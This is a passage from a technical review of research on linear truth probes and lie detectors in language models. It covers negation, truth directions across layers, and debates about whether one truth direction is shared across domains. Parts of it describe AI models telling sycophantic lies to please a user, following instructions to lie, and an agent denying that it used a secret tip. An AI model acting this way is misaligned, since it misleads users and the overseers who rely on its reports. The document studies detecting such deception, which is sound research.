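The correlations are negative for negated sentences because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still "France". A probe that detects likely text would therefore appear to detect truth on affirmative sentences but would tend to label negated sentences backwards.

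Marks and Tegmark tested this rival explanation with 10,000 texts that make no factual claim. Each text ended with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. Probes trained to separate these two groups did well on translations but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less likely text than false ones. Probes trained on both plain and negated city sentences generalised much better, so the models must represent something about truth beyond how likely the text is.

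The other datasets vary the sentence structure. Some compare numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and others join two city sentences with "and" or "or". In the "and" sentences, each part is independently true with probability 1/√2, so the whole sentence is true half the time.

Training on statements and their opposites helped even when the test sentences looked different. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences correctly classified over 95% of the sentences about Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark suggest that training on opposites cancels out features that correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. For number comparisons, such a feature might be "the first number is bigger".

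The directions separating true from false sentences also changed with depth. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for plain and negated city sentences were opposite at layer 6, roughly at right angles by layers 11 and 12, and aligned by layer 15. Model size had a similar effect. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences were opposite in the 13B model and aligned in the 70B model.

### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

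*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained the failure on negated sentences with two directions, t_G and t_P. t_G separates true from false sentences whether or not they contain a negation. t_P also separates them, but its sign depends on polarity (whether the sentence is affirmative or negated). In the two-factor model, t_G corresponds to truth (A) and t_P to the product of truth and polarity (AB).

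Suppose, for example, that a model encodes truth with strength 1 along t_G and strength 3 along t_P, and that the two directions are at right angles, so we can write each activation as a pair of numbers. The difference of means for the affirmative sentences is (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6), so we can use (1, 3) as the probe weights. If we pool the four kinds of sentence, the difference is (2, 0), which gives the weights (1, 0).

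| Sentence | True? | Activation | Affirmative probe | Pooled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | yes | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| "Paris is in Australia" | no | (−1, −3) | −10 | −1 |
| "Paris is not in Australia" | yes | (1, −3) | −8 | 1 |
| "Paris is not in France" | no | (−1, 3) | 8 | −1 |

The affirmative probe gets both affirmative sentences right by a wide margin but gets both negated ones wrong. If the two strengths were equal, the probe would be at chance on negated sentences, and if they were swapped, it would get all four sentences right.

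Bürger and colleagues found this two-dimensional structure in LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B. They built a lie detector that estimates truth and polarity separately. It classified 94% of simple statements correctly. It also detected 95% of the lies a model told in 52 scenarios that were more realistic, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

It is harder to show that t_G stands for truth alone. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G might be a combination of narrower features that could diverge on French text, for example. The reply conceded that the experiments could not rule this out, but noted that t_G had generalised to new topics, new types of statement and lies in realistic settings. Marks had pointed out this limit of joint training, which arises because negated sentences expose only the product of truth with negation.

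### Layer by layer

Bürger and colleagues analysed a single layer of each model, while Poulis and colleagues repeated the negation test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative city sentences were nearly perfect on new affirmative sentences but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data classified negated sentences well.

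They also measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer used in the earlier analysis, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_P's share was falling, and t_G explained more than t_P.

These numbers fit the two-factor model. If we treat the shares as the squared strengths c² and a², the alignment between the affirmative and negated truth directions is

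α = (0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) ≈ −0.58

at layer 7, and 0 at layer 12. An alignment of −0.58 is enough for an almost complete inversion when the signal is strong. If the average true and false sentences are six standard deviations apart, for example, the AUROC is about 0.007.

Poulis and colleagues interpret the early layers as capturing mainly sentence polarity, before the model has computed a truth direction. Calling it polarity is imprecise, because a probe that detected only polarity would score 0.5 on affirmative sentences, which all have the same polarity. The early probes must detect something closer to the product of truth and polarity, which for these sentences is whether the city and country match. This would also explain why the truth direction appears later, since a model can work out whether "Paris is not in France" is true by first checking the match and then applying the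 "not".

"Likely text" could also explain the early inversion, since it too changes sign with negation. Applying the early probes to Marks and Tegmark's dataset of likely and unlikely endings would help distinguish the two explanations. In the middle layers, neither explanation can account for one probe working on both affirmative and negated sentences.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, had attributed the differences to the models instead. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negations of the same sentences, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success:

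| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues therefore argue, against Levinstein and Herrmann, that the inconsistency lies in the language model rather than in the probe. They also checked that the probes had not created the truth direction themselves. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes for one topic scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

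But they used only one layer per model, the one where true and false sentences were furthest apart relative to their spread. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, or layer 13 in the Instruct version, close to where t_P and t_G were equally strong. We would expect success on some topics and failure on others there. We can't tell from this comparison whether the smaller models lack a consistent truth direction or form one at a later layer.

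### Arithmetic and counting

If truth probes fail early because the model hasn't finished the computation, sentences that need more computation should become readable later. Poulis and colleagues designed their nine tasks to vary the number of steps:

| Task | Example | Where probes can read the truth |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | Early to middle layers |
| One negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle layers |
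| Two facts | A sentence joining the claims that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
| Counting, two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Early to middle layers |
| Counting, five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | Late layers |
| Two counts, six cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: …" | Late layers |
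| One operation | "37 + 15 = 52." | Late layers |
| Two operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." | Late layers |
| Three operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." | Late layers |

The false equations gave answers that were off by at most 10, so a rough estimate would not expose the error. At layer 12, a probe trained on one-operation sums reached an AUROC of only about 0.65, although the truth of city sentences was already easy to decode at that layer.

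A model can handle a list of two cities without counting, by checking each city separately. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, the probes' best AUROC fell from about 1.0 to about 0.8, and it fell little further with four or five. Having to count therefore seems to matter more than the length of the list. However, sentences also got longer as the nine tasks got harder, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that sentence length played a part.

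Low transfer to the hardest tasks has more than one cause. Probes trained on other data fail on five-city lists partly because their direction fits these lists poorly, since probes trained on such lists did much better. On equations with three operations, even a probe trained on these equations reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. The model may not have computed the result, or it may have stored the equation's truth in a form that a linear probe at the last token can't read. Comparing the probes with the model's own answers would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiments did not include those answers.

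At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation sums transferred surprisingly well to facts, averaging an AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest city tasks. Arithmetic and city facts share almost no words, so this is strong evidence of a fairly general feature at that layer, though it may not extend to other kinds of truth.

### Asking the model to judge

Processing a bare sentence doesn't particularly require the model to compute whether it is true. As the first section described, the truth directions changed a lot when Poulis and colleagues added "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:" to the prompt.

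Probes trained on bare sentences did not transfer reliably to the new prompts. Performance dropped sharply at some layers for plain and negated city sentences, and there was a large gap throughout for the three counting tasks. But probes trained with different wordings of the question had similar directions, even when one wording asked for "TRUE or FALSE" and the other asked whether the model was "able to evaluate" the sentence.

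Asking for a judgement also improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. Averaged over the question prompts, AUROC rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for probes trained on one operation and reached 0.96 for probes trained on two, which had transferred only weakly without a question. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed low. In the Gemma models, transfer from counting to simple facts improved most, so the effect of the question depends on the model family.

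The question may make the model compute correctness more explicitly, or the probe may be reading the answer the model is about to give. At "Answer:", the next token will probably be something like "Yes" or "No", and a feature for the coming answer would naturally be the same for sums and cities. The controls fit this second explanation well, because the effect appeared when the prompt contained both a question and a place to answer it. The directions stayed close to those for bare sentences when "Answer:" was removed. Transfer between tasks also looked much as it did for bare sentences when the prompt had "Answer:" but an irrelevant opening sentence, or when it had the instruction "Read the following sentence".

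Testing this would require cases where the model's answer differs from the truth, as with the quirky models that answer falsely for Bob. If the probe followed the model's answer in those cases, its good transfer would be weak evidence that the model represents truth.

Instructions at the end of longer texts can also help probes transfer. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes trained on statements or short conversations transferred very poorly to longer conversations in which the lie came before the end. Adding a fixed closing instruction to think about truth and lies in the conversation improved transfer significantly, probably because the last token of a long conversation need not carry information about an earlier lie unless the prompt makes the lie relevant.

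### Which explanation fits the evidence

For city sentences in Llama-3.1-8B, the evidence favours the explanation based on layers. The probe inverts in layers 4 to 10 and recovers later, even though the training and test sentences stay the same. A probe that mixed truth and polarity in fixed proportions would behave the same way at every depth. LLaMA-2-13B shows a similar progression from opposite directions to a common one, and the late emergence of arithmetic and counting also supports this explanation.

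The two-direction explanation is still useful because it describes how the change happens. At layer 12 both directions are strong, and training on plain and negated sentences together can recover the general one. "Not yet computed" is also slightly too strong for the earliest layers, since t_G already explained about 10% of the truth-related variance at layer 7. A probe trained on an equal mixture of plain and negated sentences at that layer would better measure how much information about truth is available.

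Levinstein and Herrmann's original result is harder to explain this way. Their classifiers failed at layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model, long after the computation should have finished. Truth may have been easy to read in the middle layers of LLaMA 30b and become harder to read as the last layers prepared the next token. Azaria and Mitchell saw such a decline in LLaMA-2-7B, where accuracy on new topics fell from 83% at the middle layer to 71% at the last. LLaMA 30b may also never have formed a consistent truth direction, or the classifiers may have relied on the wrong features even though it had one. Repeating the negation test at every layer of LLaMA 30b, with balanced training data, would distinguish these possibilities.

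## One truth direction or many

In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a single probe can classify both plain and negated sentences about cities. Researchers disagree about how far such a direction extends beyond simple facts. Some find that a probe trained on one task, such as trivia, works poorly on another, such as mathematics, and conclude that language models have many separate truth directions. Others have trained probes that work on tasks absent from their training data, and conclude that a general direction probably exists. The two groups often use different kinds of labels, which explains part of the disagreement.

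### Statements and the model's own answers

The truth probes described so far mostly classify statements that researchers wrote. In other work, the model answers questions in its own words and the probe predicts whether the answer is correct. Poulis and colleagues treat these as separate research questions, with good reason.

Suppose a model has learned the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that perfectly detected what the model treats as true would classify the answer "Sydney" as true, and the researcher would count this as an error. When the labels mark whether the model's own answers are correct, more rival concepts also fit them. Models get hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, so "the question is easy" and "the model is confident" would predict many of the labels. Researchers who supply the answers can pair every question with a right and a wrong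 answer, so that question difficulty is the same for both classes.

### Evidence for separate directions

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied models' own answers on ten datasets, including trivia questions, mathematics problems and film reviews. They checked each answer against a reference and probed the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In Mistral-7b-instruct, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for probes at the last token of the reply.

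When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, most scores stayed above 0.5. But a simple confidence measure that needs no training, the lowest score the model gave to any token of its answer, usually did as well. The probes beat it mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

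The confidence baseline shows that the transferred probes added little in practice, but it doesn't show that they detect confidence, because two measures can score equally well for different reasons. Testing whether they do would require confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones. Orgad and colleagues reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so an inverted probe with an AUROC of 0.2 is reported as 0.8, and readers can't tell that it was inverted. This also raises the score expected by chance. If the AUROCs of useless probes scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, their average reported score is 0.54.

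At the end of the question, before the model had written any answer, probes already reached 0.76 on trivia and 0.72 on mathematics, so they may partly detect difficulty. They must also detect something that varies between answers to the same question, because accuracy improved when Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. For some types of error, the improvement was 30 to 40 points. If these probes mix difficulty with correctness, and trivia is hard for different reasons than mathematics, transfer could fail even if the model had a shared direction for correctness.

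Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern on seven datasets and compared the probes' directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but poorly to or from biology and mathematics. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5, and pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). The researchers also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the dimensions used by the two probes overlapped by less than 15%.

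These measurements are weaker evidence for separate directions than they may seem. If activations varied equally in all 3,584 dimensions, two random directions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would be a considerable overlap. Sparse probes can also differ when the concept is the same. When several dimensions carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and small differences between datasets can determine which one it keeps. Azizian and colleagues also point out that activations form a separate cluster for each task, but this could happen with a single concept direction, because in the two-factor model a context can shift all the activations without changing that direction.

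Later work on wrong answers suggests that the result depends on which tasks and models researchers compare. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers based on neurons whose activity predicts wrong answers and found that they failed to transfer across domains in all five models. Some did worse than chance, and classifiers trained on code averaged 0.507 on other domains. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports positive transfer among all three question-answering datasets it tested on Gemma 3 4B, including a score of 0.868 from trivia to biomedical questions. The two results are compatible because sets of factual questions have more in common with one another than with code.

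How well a probe transfers depends on the model, even when the datasets stay the same. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how far a probe beats always guessing the more common label. Across three datasets, a Llama probe kept 81% of that margin when applied to new data. Probes on Gemma and Qwen did worse than the guess on average, Gemma's by about half of their original margin and Qwen's only slightly.

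*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) gives two possible reasons why directions from different datasets are nearly orthogonal, with cosines of at most 0.154. The datasets may contain different types of error, or they may differ in prompt templates and labelling conventions. The paper favours the first explanation because directions within one dataset are much more alike. But examples within one dataset also share a template and labelling conventions, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

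### Evidence for a shared direction

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first reproduced a transfer failure in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They trained a probe on LLaMA2-7b-chat's activations for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets.

They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which came from three other kinds of task: answering short questions, summarising, and completing stories or sentences. Average accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 65% from asking the model whether the answer was right. The best probes reached 77% on Mistral-7b and 74% on LLaMA2-13b-chat, although asking LLaMA2-13b-chat directly gave 73%. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but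 ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

The labels in this experiment describe supplied answers, and where a dataset had no wrong answers, as with TriviaQA, Liu and colleagues usually asked GPT-4 to write convincing ones. A probe could have learned to recognise GPT-4's writing. That can't fully explain the results, because four of the test sets come with their own wrong options, and the difference-of-means probe reached 83%, 73%, 71% and 60% on them. The last three ask for the more sensible ending or the more likely cause or effect, so success on them is at least as much evidence for a concept such as "this answer fits" as for "this is true".

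Bao and colleagues also found broad transfer in the same study that tested negation. They trained probes on short factual statements and applied them to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on exam questions, summaries of news articles, and questions whose answers are in an accompanying text. The probes generally did better than chance, which was the study's criterion for success. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the probes trained on short statements outperformed probes trained on MMLU itself. If the truth of exam answers had an entirely separate direction, the probes trained on the exam should have done better.

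One of their tests used the model's own answers, so the kind of label doesn't fully explain the dispute. They sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the right answers but rejected only 35% of the wrong ones. This transfer is useful but far from the near-perfect separation of true and false city sentences. Poulis and colleagues suggest that harder tasks explain the weaker results on exam and trivia questions.

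*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether shared wording could explain the transfer between sets of statements, using classifiers that see only the words of a sentence and no activations. These classifiers scored close to chance on most truth datasets, and published probes on Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B transferred substantially better. However, one wording classifier trained on plain city sentences scored 0.35 on their negations, because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries that the negated set repeats with the opposite labels. A below-chance score can therefore come from reusing the same facts in both datasets, and a wording classifier is an easy way to check for this.

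### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues argue that both groups are partly right. They propose that models contain directions of every degree of generality, from some that separate true from false everywhere to some that work in a single domain. To test this, they built balanced datasets for five kinds of truth:

| Kind of truth | True or honest example | False or dishonest example |
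|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle is a polygon with three sides and three angles." | The same sentence with "four" in place of "three" |
| Empirical | "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes." | "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes." |
| Logical | "99 < 100." | "99 < 90." |
| Fictional | "Peter Pan can fly." | "Peter Pan cannot fly." |
| Ethical | A description of an action with the correct verdict, "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong" | The same description with the other verdict |

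A language model wrote the claims and their false versions, except for the ethical examples, and people removed poor ones. Ying and colleagues presented each claim as the assistant's reply to a user and averaged the activations over the reply. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth.

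Two further datasets contained other kinds of lies. One was the set in which the user asks for dishonest statements, and the other contained sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to please the user. To build the sycophantic set, Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. They then repeated each question with a biography that presented the user as an expert who favoured one option. In the dishonest examples, the user favoured a different option from the model's original answer, and the model switched to it. In the honest ones, the user favoured the original answer and the model repeated it. Because the model agrees with the user in both cases, a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

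Probes trained on the five kinds of truth reached only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, close to guessing. Probes trained on sycophantic lies exceeded 0.95 on new ones, which rules out a weak signal as the explanation. Restricting the data to questions the model had originally answered correctly gave much the same result, so the truth probes also failed when the switched answers were objectively false.

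This failure still has several possible explanations. The expert's opinion may have changed what the model computed as the right answer. The switched answer would then not be a lie, and a probe for what the model treats as true would correctly classify it as true. The successful sycophancy probe might detect a conflict between the user's opinion and the model's own solution. The format could also explain the failure, since these replies name an option such as "(D)" instead of stating a fact. Applying the fact probes to right and wrong option letters without any biography would test whether the format caused the failure.

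Format is unlikely to explain the whole failure, because probes transferred better in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in chat models, which have been further trained to act as assistants. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethical truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. The probe directions for facts and for sycophancy were also more similar in the base models. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only with stronger regularisation, a penalty on large probe weights.

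Ying and colleagues suggest that the additional training moved sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods, and that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The change in the probes is well supported in the Llama models, but its effect on behaviour is a guess, because training could make a model more agreeable and reorganise its activations without one causing the other.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe, even on the two kinds of lying. This is their main evidence that general directions exist.

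### A cosine that predicts transfer

Both sides use cosines between probes as evidence, but an ordinary cosine can be misleading. The covariance-weighted cosine, which Ying and colleagues call Mahalanobis cosine similarity, is

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / (√(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁) · √(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores and the square roots are their standard deviations, so the ratio equals the correlation between the scores.

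A two-dimensional example shows how much the two cosines can differ. Let two probes have weights w₁ = (1, 3) and w₂ = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they point in roughly opposite directions. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. The probes give similar scores because they have the same weight on the first dimension, which accounts for most of the variance in each probe's scores.

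The weighted cosine predicted transfer between the real datasets almost perfectly. In simulations with five types of data, it always explained at least 95% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary cosine explained between 1% and 55%. Ying and colleagues therefore attribute the modest correlation that Azizian and colleagues found to the use of the ordinary cosine. The low cosines in that study are poor evidence that the probes give unrelated scores, but its failed transfers remain unexplained.

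Researchers can't use the weighted cosine to predict whether a probe will work in a domain without labels. Computing it requires a second probe trained on the new domain, and anyone with the labels to train that probe could measure transfer directly. The weighted cosine is more useful for diagnosis, because it can show that two probes differ in their scores and not just in dimensions that don't affect the scores. It can't show which concept either probe detects.

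### Erasing general and specific directions

If general and specific directions coexist, removing the general ones should leave directions that work in one domain only. Ying and colleagues tested this with a method based on iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which alternates between training a probe and removing its direction:

1. Train a probe on all domains together.
2. Remove the component of every activation along the probe's direction, as in directional ablation.
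3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. This produced five general directions at right angles to one another.
4. Remove further directions shared by smaller groups of domains in the same way.
5. Train probes on each domain separately, using the remaining activations.

The five general directions separated true from false in every domain. The first had accuracies between 0.85 and 1.00. The probes from the last step remained accurate in their own domains, but most were near chance in the others. The number of directions removed before that step is unclear because the main text gives 14 and an appendix figure gives 21.

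Five orthogonal directions can represent fewer than five concepts. In the earlier example, "cat" shifts the activation by (1, 0), "happy" shifts it by (0.6, 0.8), and the best weights for detecting cats point along (0.8, −0.6). Removing that direction leaves a cat shift of (0.36, 0.48), which has length 0.6. A second probe along (0.6, 0.8) can therefore still detect cats, though "happy" now interferes with it. The method finds two orthogonal directions for one feature because the first probe's weights did not point along the original cat shift.

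The specific directions are also ambiguous. After a researcher removes everything the domains share, a probe can use any remaining property that predicts the labels in one domain. These may include quirks of how the language model wrote the false claims. High accuracy on new examples doesn't rule this out if the new examples contain the same quirks.

In another experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for directions shared by some domains but not others. They used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which changes the activations as little as possible while making the averages of the two classes equal, so no linear probe can recover the label. They erased the truth label of one domain at a time, then retrained probes on the other domains and tested them on every domain.

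Performance on the erased domain fell to chance, as the method guarantees. The retrained probes still separated the classes in their own domains, but they transferred well to only some of the other domains and failed on the rest. For example, erasing definitional truth could remove what two other domains share while leaving each with a direction of its own. This uneven transfer is better evidence of partial overlap than the domain-specific directions are, because a quirk of one dataset would not explain transfer to another.

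Ying and colleagues also fitted a model that divides the activation space into parts, each shared by a particular set of domains. The largest parts were shared by sets of three to six domains. This is a plausible summary of the results, but the model assumes that the AUROC above chance is a sum of contributions from the parts. Real AUROCs level off at 1, and eight domains have 255 possible sets, so other divisions might fit about as well.

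### Steering along the two kinds of direction

To find out whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama-8B while it processed factual questions from SimpleQA. For each question they compared a correct answer, a⁺, with a wrong answer of the same type, a⁻, such as another person's name. Their measure was the change in

log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)

On average, the domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one by 0.05, which improved the odds by about 5%. The general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07, which reduced the odds by about 7%. Effects were larger where the model already strongly favoured the right answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. The specific directions mainly made wrong answers less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong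 one.

These effects are small, and steering with random directions of the same length would help in judging them. The test also favours factual directions because all the questions are factual. The general direction came from data that included sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The result therefore shows that this general direction doesn't improve factual answers, but one fitted without the sycophancy data might behave differently.

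### Why joint training can't prove a shared concept

The case for a general truth direction depends heavily on the probe trained on all domains, but such a probe can succeed even if the domains share no truth direction.

Suppose there are seven domains, each with its own truth direction, e₁ to e₇, all at right angles. In domain 1, true statements average +6 along e₁ and false ones −6, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The other six directions carry only noise there, and the other domains work the same way. A probe for domain 1 has an AUROC of 0.5 in domain 2. Joint training with a difference of means on equal amounts of data from each domain gives the direction

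w = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₇) / √7

In every domain, the two classes have average scores along w of +6/√7 and −6/√7, or about ±2.27. The probe misclassifies 1% of the statements and has an AUROC of 0.999. It is domain-general in the sense that it separates the classes in every domain tested, but it only adds up seven unrelated features. This is the sceptic's list of cues from the disjunction problem, with the cues added instead of joined by "or".

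Azizian and colleagues observed something similar in a real model. Adding up the weights of their separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. This result is compatible with either seven separate directions or a single shared one, since seven identical probes would also add up to a good probe. They take it as evidence that the directions are orthogonal, because overlapping ones would interfere, but directions interfere only if they oppose each other.

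Ying and colleagues' data rule out complete separation, since probes transfer among the five kinds of truth. For the two kinds of lying, a joint probe could still be using a sum of separate directions. This is likely for the dishonest-instruction set, where the labels count true statements as lies. A probe that detected only truth would get these labels backwards, so a joint probe that succeeds both there and on ordinary facts must use something besides truth, such as whether the assistant does what the user expects, or a separate feature for that prompt.

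The five orthogonal general directions rule out the simplest version of the seven-domain example, in which each domain has one truth direction and w is their sum. A second direction v at right angles to w would have to satisfy v · e₁ + … + v · e₇ = 0. These seven products can't all be positive, so v can't work in every domain. The five directions don't rule out a version in which each domain has several truth directions, because one could then form several sums. This version is realistic, since the last step of the erasure experiment found four specific directions per domain.

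Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be superpositions of specific ones, and suggest this as one reason the general directions steer badly. In the example, a push of length 1 along w moves the activations only 0.38 along the direction for facts. It moves them just as far along the direction for sycophancy, which would explain some of the harm.

### What held-out domains can add

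A better test is to train the probe on several domains and apply it to one left out of training. In the seven-domain example, a probe trained on six domains would have an AUROC of 0.5 on the seventh. If the domains do share a direction, adding more of them to the training data should raise the AUROC on the domain left out.

To see how much, suppose that the average true and false statements in each domain lie at p + 2eᵢ and −(p + 2eᵢ), where p is a shared direction and eᵢ is specific to the domain. The noise again has a standard deviation of 1. With k training domains, the difference of means points along

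p + (2/k)(e₁ + … + eₖ)

because the shared part is the same everywhere while each specific part appears in only one domain. The error rate on a new domain is Φ(−1/√(1 + 4/k)):

| Training domains | Error on a new domain | Error with no shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 26% | 50% |
| 14 | 19% | 50% |
| Very many | 16% | 50% |

A probe trained on the new domain would err only 1% of the time, so we should expect a gap between transfer and in-domain performance even when a shared direction exists. Liu and colleagues found such a gap. Accuracy on the held-out tasks rose to about 70% as they increased the number of training tasks, and to 79% when they added training data from the test datasets.

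Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran a smaller test of the same kind with supplied answers. They trained either on TruthfulQA alone or on several datasets that excluded the test set. The table gives the average AUROC on two sets of multiple-choice questions and one set of factual claims.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on several other datasets |
|---|---|---|
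| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |

The three GPT-2 models gained little. They are the smallest models and the only ones without instruction training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of instruction training.

The averages leave out HaluEval, a dataset with a different structure. The TruthfulQA probes scored only 0.18 to 0.47 on it, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the dataset does contain a strong signal. Cho and colleagues explain the failure by the low cosine between the two directions, 0.08. But nearly orthogonal directions should give scores near 0.5, and a score of 0.18 means the probe's ranking was clearly inverted. The covariance-weighted cosine was probably well below zero.

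For models' own answers, the evidence from held-out tasks is less favourable. When Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, performance dropped substantially whichever task was held out. A more flexible classifier that combined 16 small neural networks did no better. They also combined the six other tasks' probes into one for the seventh, using the seventh task's labels to choose the weights, but the result was still worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. This shortfall shows that each task has a part of its own, as in the p + 2eᵢ example, but not that the shared part is zero.

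Without correction, the probes accepted 34% of the wrong answers on new tasks on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A stricter calibration method cut the average to 9%, but the probes then recognised only 24% of the right answers.

Ying and colleagues train probes jointly on several domains, but they provide less evidence for a shared truth direction than this training might suggest. Their closest test applies probes trained on facts to sycophantic lies. The AUROC is 0.74 in base models and about 0.6 in chat models, which suggests some shared structure in base models and little in chat models. A stronger test would train probes on all domains but one and test them on the omitted domain, repeating this for each domain.

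A probe trained on several domains can succeed on a held-out domain without having found a universal truth direction. With more training domains, it is more likely that one resembles the test domain, and partly overlapping directions would then be enough for transfer. Comparing the joint probe with the best single-domain probe would help distinguish these explanations. If one similar domain accounts for the whole gain, it may share something with the test domain that the other domains lack. If the joint probe does better than every single-domain probe, as in the p + 2eᵢ example, a direction common to many domains is the more likely explanation.

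## Truth, honesty and deception

A truth probe and a lie detector do different jobs, because a model can say something false by mistake and can mislead people with true sentences. When a probe seems to detect lies, it may be tracking any of at least five concepts:

- The sentence is false.
- The model takes the sentence to be false.
- The model means to mislead someone.
- The model is following an instruction to lie.
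- The text looks like lying, because it or the prompt contains denials, excuses or talk of deceit.

All five usually apply when a researcher tells a model to lie and it does. The table lists cases on which they disagree.

| Case | False | Taken to be false | Meant to mislead | Told to lie | Looks like lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lie: told to deceive, the model says the capital of France is Lyon | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
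| Uninstructed lie: a trading agent denies using a secret tip | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Honest error: a model that has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital says so | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Accidental truth: the same model, told to lie, says "Canberra" | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fiction: a guilty thief in a story denies the theft | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Quotation: an actor rehearses a made-up excuse | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
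| Sarcasm: the model calls the Mona Lisa "utterly unknown" | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Role-play: a medieval farmer says the Sun circles the Earth | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Misleading omission: the model praises a car's engine and leaves out the failing brakes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| True denial: "No, I didn't delete the file" | no | no | no | no | yes |

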